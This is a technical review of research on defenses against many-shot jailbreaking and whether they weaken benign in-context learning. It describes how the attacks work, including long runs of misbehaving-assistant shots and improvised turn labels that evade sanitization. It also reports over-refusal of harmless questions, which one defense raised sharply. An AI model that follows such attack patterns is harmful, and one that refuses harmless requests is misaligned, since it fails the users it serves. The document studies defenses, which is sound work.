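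Reinforcement learning can also change how concentrated a model's probabilities are, which researchers describe as a change in its effective temperature. A high temperature spreads the probabilities out, and a low one concentrates them. At temperature T, each token's probability is proportional to its original value raised to the power 1/T. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%, and the NLL of the less likely token falls from 2.3 to 1.4. A model whose probabilities have become too concentrated will therefore assign a high NLL to wordings it would not choose, and raising the temperature should lower that NLL substantially.

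Anil and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring Claude 2.0 at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. A temperature of 1.3 gave the lowest intercept, but the improvement was small compared with the rise during reinforcement learning, so they concluded that temperature was not the main cause. However, they used insulting answers to harmless questions, and the rise came from ordinary reinforcement learning. They did not test the benign answers or the smaller model from the targeted experiment. Temperature is probably not the main cause there either, but this test is only indirect evidence.

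A mismatch in style would explain why the curve rose, but not fully why it was flat. If the test answers had become less familiar, the model had more to learn from the examples, since they displayed the style it had moved away from. A model with intact in-context learning might be expected to adapt to that style, at least partly, over 30 examples. The explanation that the model had nothing left to learn is therefore weaker here than after supervised fine-tuning.

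The extra NLL could still have harmless explanations. Much of it could reflect individual word choices, which no example would help to predict. The model may also have come to assign such high probability to its own style that 30 examples were too few to shift it. That second case would, however, hurt some users. A company that puts 30 of its own customer replies in a prompt wants the model to imitate their tone, and a model that kept its own style would serve the company badly even if every answer were accurate.

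Arora and colleagues also found that preference-based training did more than shift starting beliefs in their small models. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The training lowered the probability of outputs from all five sources, including the one it favoured, and changed the learning curves enough that every formula fitted them less well. Anil and colleagues used a different method, so this result shows only that such side effects can occur.

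The experiment also cannot show that the attacks in the training mix caused the flat curve, because the plots for ordinary reinforcement learning track only harmful answers. To isolate the effect of the defense, researchers would need the benign curve of a second model trained for the same number of steps on the usual prompts without the attacks.

### Benign tasks outside the training data

Testing on a task that the model had not practised would avoid much of this ambiguity. Anil and colleagues found power laws on six datasets unrelated to safety that were candidates for such a test: TriviaQA, Winogrande, LogiQA (logical reasoning), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CREAK (whether claims about people and things are true). But they ran all six on the base model behind Claude 2.0, and they tested the trained models only on the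 four combinations of harmful and benign material.

Rerunning the six datasets on the trained models would have been informative but not decisive. Trivia examples can lower NLL just by showing that answers are a few words long, and a model could still pick up answer length from examples even if it had lost the ability to learn a new rule from them.

Another of Anil and colleagues' analyses suggests that similar-looking curves can differ in important ways. They fitted a joint formula for the number of shots n and the model's size N, measured in parameters:

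NLL(n, N) = C₁(1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + C₂(1 + N/N₀)^(−β).

In this formula, a larger model has a lower NLL at both ends of the curve, but the exponent α for learning from examples is the same at every size. The formula fitted TruthfulQA and GSM8K well in an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, but did not seem to fit a test in which the examples led the model to express psychopathic traits. On the harmful tasks tested in the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger exponents. A defense's effect on benign curves therefore may not predict its effect on harmful ones, or vice versa, and results from a small model may not carry over to a large one.

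Arora and colleagues compared curves for Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's ordinary instruction tuning, rather than training against the attack. Their tests included two reasoning benchmarks, three personality tests and a set of harmful requests. The instruction-tuned model generally learned better from examples than the base model, except on the harmful requests. Training that includes safety can evidently coexist with good benign learning. But the instruction tuning also taught many useful skills and did not prevent many-shot jailbreaking, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much an effective defense would impair benign learning.

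Researchers could decide between the two readings of the flat curve by testing the model on an unrelated task that it can learn only from its prompt, such as sorting messages under arbitrary symbols whose meanings vary between prompts. They would run the versions from before and after the targeted training on the same prompts, first with up to 30 shots and then at the lengths of real attacks. If both versions improved equally with more examples, the flat curve on benign answers would most likely mean that the model had nothing left to learn from the benign examples. If the trained version improved less, and refusals did not account for the difference, it would have lost some of its ability to learn from examples. A third version, trained on the same amount of ordinary conversation, would show whether the attacks in the training data caused the loss.

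The closest follow-up came in 2025 from Ackerman and Panickssery; Panickssery also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The two reproduced the power law for harmful answers on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and their fine-tuning flattened its slope, which the training in the earlier experiments had not done. They also tested benign learning directly, with the parity task.

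## A fine-tuning experiment that tested benign learning directly

On the parity task, the model that Ackerman and Panickssery trained to resist many-shot jailbreaking had almost the same learning curve as the original. Answers on this task are right or wrong regardless of style, so the result is easier to interpret than the likelihood curves of Anil and colleagues. But the result comes from one artificial task, and the training data included number puzzles meant to preserve the ability that the task measures.

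### The training data

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They used about 4,000 prompts, a mix of attacks, ordinary conversations and number puzzles.

Each attack contained at least 8 shots of an assistant misbehaving, then a final request and a safe reply. In one set, the assistant answered harmful questions, and the prompts had up to 49 shots, the most that would reliably fit. In the other, it insulted the user, and the prompts had up to 65 shots. The researchers built 24 attacks of each length for each set. If they used every length in these ranges, about 2,400 of the 4,000 prompts were attacks. They trained the model only on the safe reply at the end, not on the bad behaviour before it.

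Half of the attacks used the model's real turn markers. The other half put the whole invented dialogue inside one user message with improvised speaker labels, as an attacker facing input sanitization would have to do.

The ordinary conversations, about science and everyday matters, were meant to maintain normal conversational ability. The number puzzles were "a small number" of program-generated sequence-prediction tasks meant to preserve in-context learning. All the examples in a puzzle were in the user's message, and the model was trained to give the correct final answer.

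The training was light, with one pass through the data and a learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights) of 10⁻⁶. The researchers chose 4,000 prompts because the model stopped improving on held-out data at about that point in pilot runs. They capped each prompt at 8,192 tokens, so the total was at most about 33 million tokens, roughly a thirtieth of what Anil and colleagues used in their supervised fine-tuning.

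### A flatter harmful slope

Ackerman and Panickssery tested the fine-tuned model on attacks with up to 48 shots, drawn from four datasets. Two of the datasets had been used for the training attacks, and the other two were new to the model. For 100 final requests, they measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful reply as the number of shots grew. The NLL fell steadily in the original model, but much more slowly and often not at all in the fine-tuned one.

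They also had two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judge the replies to the longest attacks. The original model was highly vulnerable, and fine-tuning almost eliminated successful attacks. When the examples showed an assistant insulting the user, the difference was already large at 4 shots. Each judge approved 58% of the original model's replies and 98% of the fine-tuned model's.

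Ackerman and Panickssery think their training changed the slope, unlike that of Anil and colleagues, because it included attacks with improvised labels. They write that the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set without those attacks. This may well be part of the explanation, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

One such difference is the length of the training attacks. Anil's team tested their model on attacks up to three times as long as any it had trained on, whereas the later tests used up to 48 shots, which was within the training range. The flatter slope could therefore partly reflect practice at those lengths, and it might not continue beyond them. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge this possibility but argue against it because the earlier experiments found no change of slope as attacks grew to hundreds of shots. However, training had not flattened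 the slope in those earlier models, so this is weak evidence that a flattened slope would stay flat.

Whatever the cause, this defense reduced how much the model learned from harmful examples, at least up to 48 shots, so a benign test is more informative here than in the earlier experiments.

### The parity task

Ackerman and Panickssery adapted the parity task from Agarwal, Singh and colleagues' work on many-shot learning. Each shot consists of 16 binary digits followed by 16 labels, each "odd" or "even". The prompt contains 1 to 64 shots and no instructions, so the model has to infer from the shots how the labels depend on the digits.

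The paper does not spell out the rule. The usual version is running parity, in which each label records whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. *Your Context Is Not an Array* (2024) uses a task of this kind to study how language models learn simple algorithms. A shot might look like this, except that the prompt would not show the count in the middle row:

| Position | 1–4 | 5–8 | 9–12 | 13–16 |
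|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Ones so far | 1 1 2 3 | 3 3 4 4 | 5 6 7 7 | 7 8 8 9 |
| Labels | odd odd even odd | odd odd even even | odd even odd odd | odd even even odd |

The first digit is 1, so the count is one and the label is "odd". The second is 0, so neither changes. The third is 1, so the count becomes two and the label becomes "even".

A model can produce these labels without counting, by repeating the label it has just written if the next digit is 0 and switching it if the next digit is 1. Giving only the final label would be harder. As *Your Context Is Not an Array* explains, a transformer (the type of network behind these models) does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it would have to process the whole sequence in one step. Writing a label for every digit spreads the work over 16 steps.

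The description also fits a simpler rule, in which each label depends only on its own digit, "odd" for 1 and "even" for 0. A capable model could probably learn that rule from one or two shots. But in preliminary tests, Ackerman and Panickssery found that performance kept improving with more shots, up to a point, so running parity is the more likely reading.

The task suits a test of benign learning because a model can't infer what to do with a row of digits without examples. However, the words "odd" and "even" hint at parity, a concept the model learned in its original training, so part of the improvement may come from recognizing a familiar rule. Replacing the two words with arbitrary symbols would remove the hint.

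### An "essentially identical" curve

The fine-tuned model's performance on the parity task was "essentially identical" to the original's. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that it can still master new tasks through in-context learning.

The shape of the curve supports them. The original model improved with more shots, so the result avoids the ambiguity of the flat benign curves that Anil and colleagues found. If the fine-tuned model followed the same curve, it improved too, so it was still using its examples. The training also had not taught it this task in advance, or it would have performed better with only a few shots.

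The significance of the match depends on the accuracy the two models reached, but the paper's text gives no numbers for the comparison. The original model improved in preliminary tests, so it must have risen above chance at some point, and fine-tuning could have removed that gain. But if the gain was small, losing all of it would have had little visible effect.

The scoring method also matters. Guessing gets 50% if each label counts separately, but succeeds only about once in 65,536 attempts if the whole row has to be right. Mistakes also carry over in running parity, because each label builds on the one before. If a model writes the wrong label at position 5 and then applies the rule perfectly to its own output, every label from position 5 to the end will be wrong.

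The table shows how often a model would get a whole row right if it had the same chance of applying the rule correctly at each of the 16 steps.

| Steps correct | Whole rows correct |
|---|---|
| 99% | 85% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 70% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 0.03% |

If a model usually applies the rule correctly, scoring whole rows would make the test very sensitive, since a drop in accuracy from 99% to 95% per step would almost halve the score. A much larger drop, from 70% to 60%, would not show up because both scores would round to zero. Two curves that coincide at 80% are therefore much better evidence that per-step accuracy is unchanged than two that coincide near zero.

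Sampling error also limits the conclusion. With 100 test rows at each number of shots and scores near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference between two independent scores is about ±14 points. Agreement along the whole curve would narrow this interval, unless all the points used the same test rows.

### Practice on similar tasks

The number puzzles in the training data are the most important complication because they resemble the parity task. Both consist of numbers generated by a program, and both require the model to find a pattern and apply it to a final case.

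If a few such puzzles are enough to protect in-context learning, developers should include them in a defense. But the experiment then measures the combined effect of training on the attacks and the puzzles. In an invented example, training on the attacks alone would lower accuracy on the parity task at 64 shots by 10 points, and the puzzles would raise it by 10. The curves would match even though training on the attacks had done harm. The 10-point loss might remain on tasks that the puzzles did not help with, such as sorting messages or imitating a writing style.

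The mixture also allows the model to learn a cruder distinction than the intended one, which is to ignore examples that lead towards harm and follow all others. In the training data, a user message packed with dialogue was always an attack, and a user message packed with examples to follow always consisted of numbers. A model could therefore learn to ignore examples written as dialogue and follow examples written as numbers. It would resist the attacks and pass the parity test, but if a user pasted 40 customer questions and replies into one message and asked for another reply in the same style, it would ignore the examples.

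The ordinary conversations give some protection against this, because the model had to continue them sensibly. But they were formatted as real exchanges between user and assistant, whereas the customer replies would all be inside one user message, as in the attacks with improvised labels. A benign test in that format, with text instead of digits, would show whether the model had learned the crude rule.

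It is also unclear how much of any change came from training on the attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery compared the original model with one fine-tuned on all three kinds of data, but they did not train a control model on the conversations and puzzles alone. The table shows what could be learned from training two additional versions.

| Version | Attacks | Conversations | Number puzzles | Purpose |
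|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No | No | Starting point |
| Fine-tuned, as published | Yes | Yes | Yes | Effect of the whole defense |
| Benign-data control | No | Yes | Yes | Comparing it with the published version isolates the effect of the attacks |
| No puzzles | Yes | Yes | No | Comparing it with the published version shows how much the puzzles protect |

The additional versions should receive the same amount of training as the published one, with more ordinary conversations replacing whatever is left out. Otherwise, a difference between versions could come from the length of training. If the version without puzzles also kept its parity curve, that would be considerably stronger evidence that training against the attack is harmless in itself. If it lost accuracy while the published version did not, the puzzles would be essential to preserving that accuracy, and finding out which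 other abilities need similar protection would become urgent.

Even with these gaps, the parity result rules out the pessimistic view that a model learns from all examples through a single, indivisible mechanism. In this model, the defense flattened the harmful slope without also flattening the curve on parity, which would be impossible with such a mechanism. The puzzles may have helped the defense separate the two.

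### A short context window and a small model

Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens and list its small size as a limitation of their study. According to Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the window is much larger. Meta first trained its Llama 3.1 models with a window of about 8,000 tokens, then extended it to 128,000. The paper lists the 8-billion-parameter Instruct version among the long-context models, but not the earlier Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta released three months before.

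Software settings may explain the discrepancy. One packaged copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Hugging Face has a maximum window of 128,000 tokens but uses 8,192 by default. The figure could also come from confusion with the earlier model. Either way, the experiment was limited to 8,192 tokens, although the model can handle more.

Ackerman and Panickssery estimated from the fine-tuned model's slope on one set of harmful questions that attacks would begin to work at about 256 shots. Such a prompt would take around 32,000 tokens, which is about a quarter of the context window that Meta reports, although they describe it as about four times as long as the window. They could therefore have tested a 256-shot attack directly, and their projection implies that some would have succeeded. Stopping those attacks might take heavier training, which could have a greater effect on benign learning.

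The benign test was short as well. It used more shots than the attacks, 64 against 48, but probably fewer tokens. A 48-shot attack takes around 6,000 tokens at the rate implied by the projection, about 125 tokens per shot. A parity shot contains 32 digits and labels, which would take 32 to 64 tokens depending on the spacing, so 64 shots would take between 2,000 and 4,000. If fine-tuning had made the model treat very long prompts as likely attacks, the parity task might have been too short to show it.

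Zou and colleagues showed with their 64,000-token prompts that longer benign tests of this model are practical. Repeating some of their classification tests on the fine-tuned version would test a different kind of learning, with prompts much longer than the training prompts.

The result may also not hold for larger models, since the experiment tested only Llama 3.1 8B. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this model resists attacks with improvised labels partly because it is too weak to recognize the labels as marking turns in a conversation. A stronger model would recognize them more easily and so might need more training to resist. That training might also do more harm to its benign in-context learning, since larger models tend to make better use of examples. On the other hand, a stronger model might be better at telling harmful patterns from harmless ones. The experiment cannot show which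 of these effects would be larger.

### Conversation and over-refusal

Ackerman and Panickssery also checked whether the fine-tuned model could still hold a normal conversation. They used MT-Bench, a standard benchmark in which a model answers open-ended questions over two turns and GPT-4 grades the replies on a ten-point scale.

| MT-Bench turn | Original | Fine-tuned | Loss | 95% interval for the loss |
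|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.25 | 8.34 | −0.09 | −0.63 to 0.45 |
| Second | 7.45 | 7.12 | 0.33 | −0.28 to 0.94 |
| Both | 7.85 | 7.73 | 0.12 | −0.33 to 0.57 |

The overall loss of 0.12 points is small and could easily be due to chance. The benchmark could have missed a loss of about half a point, but it rules out a serious decline in ordinary conversation.

The measured loss comes entirely from the second turn, where the model has to build on the first and where a problem with using context would appear. But the interval for the second turn includes zero, and the gap between the two turns is only about as large as its standard error, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In any case, MT-Bench conversations are short and contain no list of examples to learn from.

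The researchers tested for over-refusal with 400 requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark designed to measure it. Half were harmful, and half were harmless but sounded dangerous. After fine-tuning, the model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests. It refused slightly more of the harmful ones, but this difference was not significant.

This makes it unlikely that the defense had made the model more inclined to refuse in general, a common side effect of safety training. It also addresses a concern about the parity task, where a more cautious model might have refused to continue a puzzling list of digits. However, the OR-Bench requests come one at a time, and the training had taught the model to refuse mainly in long prompts.

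### Preferences after long conversations

The defense's least favourable results come from long conversations. Ackerman and Panickssery gave both models the same sets of conversations and compared their replies to the final message in each. Two sets consisted of unrelated harmful requests that the assistant had refused. The "Nice" set consisted of unrelated harmless questions with helpful answers. The last set came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations between real users and chatbots, where each message may depend on earlier ones.

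Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies in two ways. In the paired test, they chose the more appropriate of the two replies. In the yes/no test, they classified a single reply as appropriate or not. The first number in each cell is for the fine-tuned model and the second is for the original.

| Conversation | Judge | Preferred in pairs | Approved singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, first set | Sonnet | 48% / 36% | 99% / 100% |
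| Refusals, first set | GPT-4 | 52% / 29% | 98% / 99% |
| Refusals, second set | Sonnet | 67% / 15% | 99% / 100% |
| Refusals, second set | GPT-4 | 70% / 11% | 99% / 100% |
| Nice | Sonnet | 23% / 52% | 99% / 100% |
| Nice | GPT-4 | 20% / 59% | 97% / 98% |
| Chatbot Arena | Sonnet | 22% / 53% | 88% / 93% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 | 18% / 53% | 69% / 78% |

The judges mostly preferred the fine-tuned model's refusals, which were more closely tailored to each request. In harmless conversations, they preferred the original model by more than two to one. The judges saw every pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. Each pair of percentages adds up to less than 100, presumably because a judge sometimes changed its choice when the order changed.

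These preferences are very unlikely to be due to chance. All four results for harmless conversations have p-values below 0.001, meaning that if the judges had no preference between the models, a difference at least this large would appear less than once in a thousand tests.

Ackerman and Panickssery find it reassuring that the yes/no test showed no significant differences, but the test on Chatbot Arena was too small to support much reassurance. GPT-4 approved 69% of the fine-tuned model's replies there and 78% of the original's. The 95% interval for this difference runs from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 3, so the result is compatible with a loss of 15 or 20 points, which would be serious. With Sonnet as the judge, the drop was 5 points, with an interval from a loss of 13 to a gain of 3. The original model also scored higher in all the remaining comparisons, usually by one point, but the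 judges rated the same replies, so these are not eight independent results.

Comparing the two models' replies conversation by conversation might have given a clearer answer. The published intervals match the standard formula for two separate samples of 100 replies, but both models replied to the same conversations. The researchers could therefore have counted how many replies changed from approved to rejected and how many changed the other way. If GPT-4 approved only the original model's reply in 12 conversations and only the fine-tuned model's in 3, the loss would still be 9 points, but the interval would run from about 2 to 16 and exclude zero. If the counts were 20 and 11, the interval would include zero. The existing judgments should be enough to determine whether it does.

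The yes/no test also measured something narrower than the quality of a reply. The judge was told to decide whether the reply went against typical safety training and to disregard how thorough or clever it was, so a reply that ignored everything the user had said earlier could pass. The wording was also confusing. The judge was asked first whether the reply broke safety norms and then whether it was appropriate, so "yes" could mean that the reply was bad or that it was good. This confusion may explain some of the rejections on Chatbot Arena, particularly since the researchers report that neither model ever wrote anything truly inappropriate.

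### A change of style or a loss of context

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the preference for the original model to style. After fine-tuning, the model used fewer lists and explained less in ordinary conversation. Meta's training had encouraged lists and explanations, and AI judges may well favour them. The researchers expect that a larger and more varied set of training conversations would reduce the difference.

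Their examples fit this account, although the answers differ in more than formatting. When asked how to reduce the risk of diabetes, the original model gave a numbered list with headings, and the fine-tuned model gave similar advice in a paragraph. Another user asked whether a stiff door key would get worse. The fine-tuned model said that it probably would and that the lock might eventually jam. The original model also suggested lubricating the key and checking the lock, which the user would probably find more useful, whatever the style.

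The training conversations are a plausible cause. The model learned to reproduce the assistant's replies in them, and one of the two collections was meant for fine-tuning very small models, so the replies in that collection may have been simple. A few hundred such conversations could have shifted how the model writes by default.

The training may instead have made the model worse at using long conversations. Training on the attacks taught it to give a reply unlike the many before it. If this habit carried over to harmless conversations, the model might pay less attention to what the user had said earlier or to the style of its own previous answers. The parity task could not detect this kind of loss in benign in-context learning.

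The judges could not test this directly, because they saw only the final message and the replies. If a user had asked for a vegetarian menu early on and then wrote "suggest a dessert", a judge would not know that a dessert with gelatine was a mistake. Style is therefore a more natural explanation for what the judges noticed, and their verdicts provide almost no evidence that the fine-tuned model used context well. Ackerman and Panickssery call the refusals that the judges preferred contextually appropriate, but the judges could assess only how well they suited the final request. The training had also included similarly tailored refusals, so the model may have learned them there rather than from the conversation.

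The MT-Bench scores do not establish whether conversation length caused the model's losses. The model kept its score in short conversations and lost in long ones, but the long conversations were tested by having judges compare two replies side by side. Judges making such comparisons can react to differences too slight to change a score. On the Nice set, for example, they approved nearly every reply from both models and still strongly preferred one model's replies.

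A simple control would be to ask both models the same final questions without the preceding conversations. The Nice set is suitable because its questions are unrelated and make sense alone. If the judges still preferred the original model by about the same margin, the training would have changed the model's default style, regardless of the conversation's length. If the preference appeared only after a long conversation, the training would have changed how the model responds to context.

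The benign-data control would separately test whether the attacks caused the change. If a model trained only on the conversations and puzzles lost to the original by the same margin, the attacks would not be the cause. They probably would be if it lost by much less.

Chatbot Arena needs a different test because many of its final messages make sense only in context. Judges should see the whole conversation, and the answers to at least some final questions should depend on an earlier fact or instruction, such as the request for a vegetarian menu. Researchers could then mark each reply as right or wrong, and a preference for lists would no longer matter.

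## Comparisons of defenses on general and long-document benchmarks

Ackerman and Panickssery tested benign learning in one small model. Chen and colleagues compared six defenses on up to four models, using five benchmarks of general ability and two of long-document reading. The two defenses that retrain the model usually lost between 1.5 and 5 points. SafeEnd, the method Chen and colleagues propose, lost less than 1 point on every benchmark. However, Chen and colleagues did not compare scores with and without examples in the prompt on any of the seven benchmarks. One benchmark includes some learning from examples, but it was too hard for the smaller models to show a loss.

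### What SafeEnd adds to a prompt

SafeEnd places one fixed example after the user's final question. In the example, a user asks how to get past a system's security checks, and the assistant refuses. Chen and colleagues add the same example to every prompt, harmful or harmless, which delays the answer to a 64-shot prompt by about 0.05 seconds.

The refusal example reduces attack success far more at the end of the prompt than at the start or in the middle. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 32-shot attacks built from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defense. They succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end.

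Chen and colleagues explain the effect by treating each example in a prompt as a small step of training. In their account, harmful examples gradually shift the model's activations for a harmful question away from the region where it refuses. The refusal example shifts them back:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

Z(x) stands for the activations at question x, and each Δ is a shift. Chen and colleagues argue that the second shift is large because safety training taught the model to give nearly the same refusal to many different harmful requests. One refusal can then outweigh dozens of harmful examples.

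That reasoning should also raise a concern about harmless prompts. If 64 labelled messages shift a model towards a classification task, the refusal adds its own large shift. That shift may do no harm if its direction doesn't matter for the task, or if harmless questions lie too far from the refusal region for it to make a difference. A benign learning curve with SafeEnd would show whether either is true, but Chen and colleagues did not plot one.

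The equation also makes sense only if Z(x) refers to the point where the answer begins. Llama and Qwen models process text from left to right, so an example placed after the question can't change their activations at the question. It can only affect what they compute afterwards, including the answer.

The paper also leaves unclear how a model is supposed to answer a harmless question followed by a refusal. Suppose the prompt lists "cheese: fromage" and "bread: pain", ends with "milk:", and then continues with the security question and its refusal. If these are separate turns, the last question in the conversation already has an answer. If everything is in one user message, the model has to work out that it should go back to "milk:". The benchmark scores suggest that models usually managed this. The paper does not show the exact format, but the released code may.

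### Benchmark scores and attack success

The comparison includes two training defenses, MTSA and MUSE. *MTSA* (Guo, Li et al., 2025) trains an attacking model and a target model against each other over three rounds. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng et al., 2025) searches for conversations that lead to harm and trains the target to prefer a safer reply at each risky turn. Both methods address attacks that unfold gradually in conversation, and both train on attacks of at most five turns. Their effects on benign performance may therefore differ from those of targeted fine-tuning on long lists of harmful examples.

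The table gives the main results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and Loong and LongBench v2 test long-document reading. Attack success is measured for 32-shot attacks that use HarmBench requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

| Defense | Attack success | GSM8K | Loong | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 78.1 | 28.4 | 27.0 |
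| MTSA | 28.0% | 74.8 | 25.8 | 24.5 |
| MUSE | 25.0% | 75.8 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 77.8 | 28.0 | 26.8 |

Taken at face value, the results show that SafeEnd gives far more protection than MTSA or MUSE and lowers benchmark scores much less. The pattern is much the same on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a model of similar size from Alibaba. MTSA lowered its scores by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 2.9 on Loong and 3.0 on LongBench v2. MUSE lowered them by 2.8, 1.9 and 1.5 points, and SafeEnd by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the same drops as on Llama. Attack success fell from 39.5% to 16.5% with MTSA, 14.5% with MUSE and 3.5% with SafeEnd.

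Chen and colleagues also tried three other run-time defenses. The In-Context Defense inserts ten refusal examples, a perplexity filter blocks prompts to which the model assigns low probability, and goal prioritization generates five candidate answers and ranks them. Each lowered Llama's Loong score by 0.6 or 0.7 points but left attack success between 52.0% and 56.5%.

The filter lost 0.6 points on Loong. Because it doesn't change the prompts it lets through, this loss must come from blocked prompts or random variation. If it came from random variation, SafeEnd's loss of 0.4 points could easily be random too.

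According to *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), Meta reported using supervised fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 more resistant to many-shot jailbreaking, so the "undefended" Llama model already had some defense. The comparison therefore measures the loss from adding another defense. If Meta's training had already weakened benign in-context learning, that loss would affect every row of the table, and the comparison would not show it. The same applies to Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment, which started from the same model.

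### What Loong measures

*Leave No Document Behind* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Loong, a benchmark that tests how well models combine information from several documents. It has 1,600 questions in English and Chinese about financial reports, legal cases and academic papers. A typical question comes with 11 documents, and the prompts range from 10,000 to 250,000 tokens. Some questions require finding a fact in one document. Others require comparing figures across companies, sorting court judgments by type of case or working out the order in which papers cite one another.

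In all of these, the question specifies the task and the documents supply the facts, whereas a model that learns from examples has to infer the task from them. The two abilities overlap, since Zou and colleagues found that models often classify a message by finding a similar example and reusing its label, which resembles finding a relevant passage in a report. A large fall on Loong would therefore be a warning sign for some kinds of in-context learning, but a steady score would be much weaker evidence that learning was intact, because a model could lose the ability to infer a rule and still find passages.

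Loong could at least reveal a loss in performance, because its answers are free text and a model can't reach 28.4 by picking options at random. A language model grades each answer out of 100. Wang and colleagues report both the average grade and the share of answers with a perfect grade, while *Realize What Matters* (2026) counts only perfect answers as correct. The two measures can differ widely, as GPT-4o's average grade was 53.5 but only 26% of its answers were perfect. Chen and colleagues give GPT-4o a score of 56.0, so they probably used the average grade.

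Chen and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but the sampling error can be bounded. Grades between 0 and 100 with an average of 28.4 have a standard deviation of at most 45. If they used all 1,600 questions, the standard error of each score is at most about 1.1 points, and the 95% interval for the difference between two independent scores extends at most about 3.1 points either side. With an interval that wide, MTSA's loss of 2.6 points could be anything from a gain of 0.5 to a loss of 5.7, and SafeEnd's loss of 0.4 is compatible with a true loss of 3 points.

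Both models answered the same questions, so the real intervals are probably narrower. MTSA and MUSE also lost similar amounts on Qwen, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The Loong results are therefore some evidence that multi-turn safety training made these models worse at reading long documents. That would matter to users, but it is different from losing the ability to learn from examples.

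### A score close to guessing

*LongBench v2* is more relevant because it includes a category called long in-context learning. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) wrote its 503 four-option multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. To make the benchmark difficult, they rejected any question that three fast models all answered correctly or that a human reviewer solved within three minutes. Human experts with 15 minutes per question scored 53.7%.

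Random guessing would answer 25% of the questions correctly on average, or about 126. The undefended Llama model answered 27.0% correctly, or 136. The standard error is about 2 points, so this score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Always choosing C would have scored higher, at about 30%.

This is a floor effect: the undefended model scores so low that a defense can't lower its score much. SafeEnd's loss of 0.2 points amounts to one question, and MTSA's 24.5% is slightly below the expected score from guessing. With two independent sets of 503 questions, the true loss would have to be about 8 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but the undefended model scores only 2 points above guessing.

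The long in-context learning category contains 81 questions. Forty are about user guides, 20 require translating an unfamiliar language with a vocabulary book, and 21 ask the model to classify something after seeing many labelled examples. Only these 21, about 4% of the benchmark, resemble the many-shot tasks that a defense is most likely to affect.

Bai and colleagues also tested models on the questions without the long texts. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 23.5% of the long in-context learning questions correctly with the texts (19 questions) and 24.7% without them (20 questions). The texts therefore gave the model no measurable benefit that a defense could remove.

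GPT-4o did benefit from the texts, scoring 58.0% in this category with them and 32.1% without, a difference of 21 questions. A defense that removed that whole gain would have lowered GPT-4o's total on the benchmark by about 4.2 points. In Chen and colleagues' test, SafeEnd lowered the total from 54.2% to 53.9%.

This is the most relevant result in the comparison because it makes a complete loss of learning from long material unlikely, but it is weak evidence against a smaller loss. The standard error of the difference would be about 3 points if the samples were independent, though it should be smaller because the questions were the same. The many-shot questions are also too few to affect the total much. If GPT-4o's gain on them was typical of the category, losing all of it would mean five or six fewer correct answers, or about 1 point.

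Chen and colleagues could make the result more informative, without rerunning the models, by publishing the scores for each category and the number of answers that changed. Even then, 21 questions would be too few for a firm conclusion. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark's small size may make results less stable. They could not afford to expand it, since collecting the 503 questions had already cost 100,000 yuan and taken more than two months.

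### Refusals of harmless questions

The clearest drawback in the comparison is over-refusal. Chen and colleagues measured it with XSTest, whose harmless questions superficially resemble harmful ones, and OKTest, which covers more ordinary requests. The table gives the percentage of harmless questions that each model refused or failed to answer helpfully.

| Model and test | No defense | MUSE | SafeEnd |
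|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, XSTest | 9.0% | 28.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama, OKTest | 8.0% | 17.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen, XSTest | 19.3% | 25.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen, OKTest | 1.6% | 11.6% | 3.2% |

MUSE raised Llama's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions by 19 points. With 250 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 3.4 points, so the rise is far too large to be due to chance. SafeEnd had little effect on refusals, although it doubled Qwen's low refusal rate on OKTest. Chen and colleagues do not report over-refusal for MTSA.

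Refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous could also distort a test of learning from examples. A model that refuses 28% of such questions might refuse to classify a bank customer's message about a stolen card.

### Problems in the reported numbers

Chen and colleagues summarise the effect of each defense with an average over all seven benchmarks. For Llama, the average falls from 33.9 to 33.6 with SafeEnd and to 31.3 with MTSA. But six of the benchmarks are scored out of 100, and MT-Bench, the conversation benchmark, is scored out of 10. The average therefore understates declines in conversation, since a fall from 7.1 to 6.5 on MT-Bench counts as 0.6 points instead of 6. Putting MT-Bench on the same scale as the others raises SafeEnd's average loss from 0.3 to 0.4 points and MTSA's from 2.6 to 3.4, but doesn't change the ranking.

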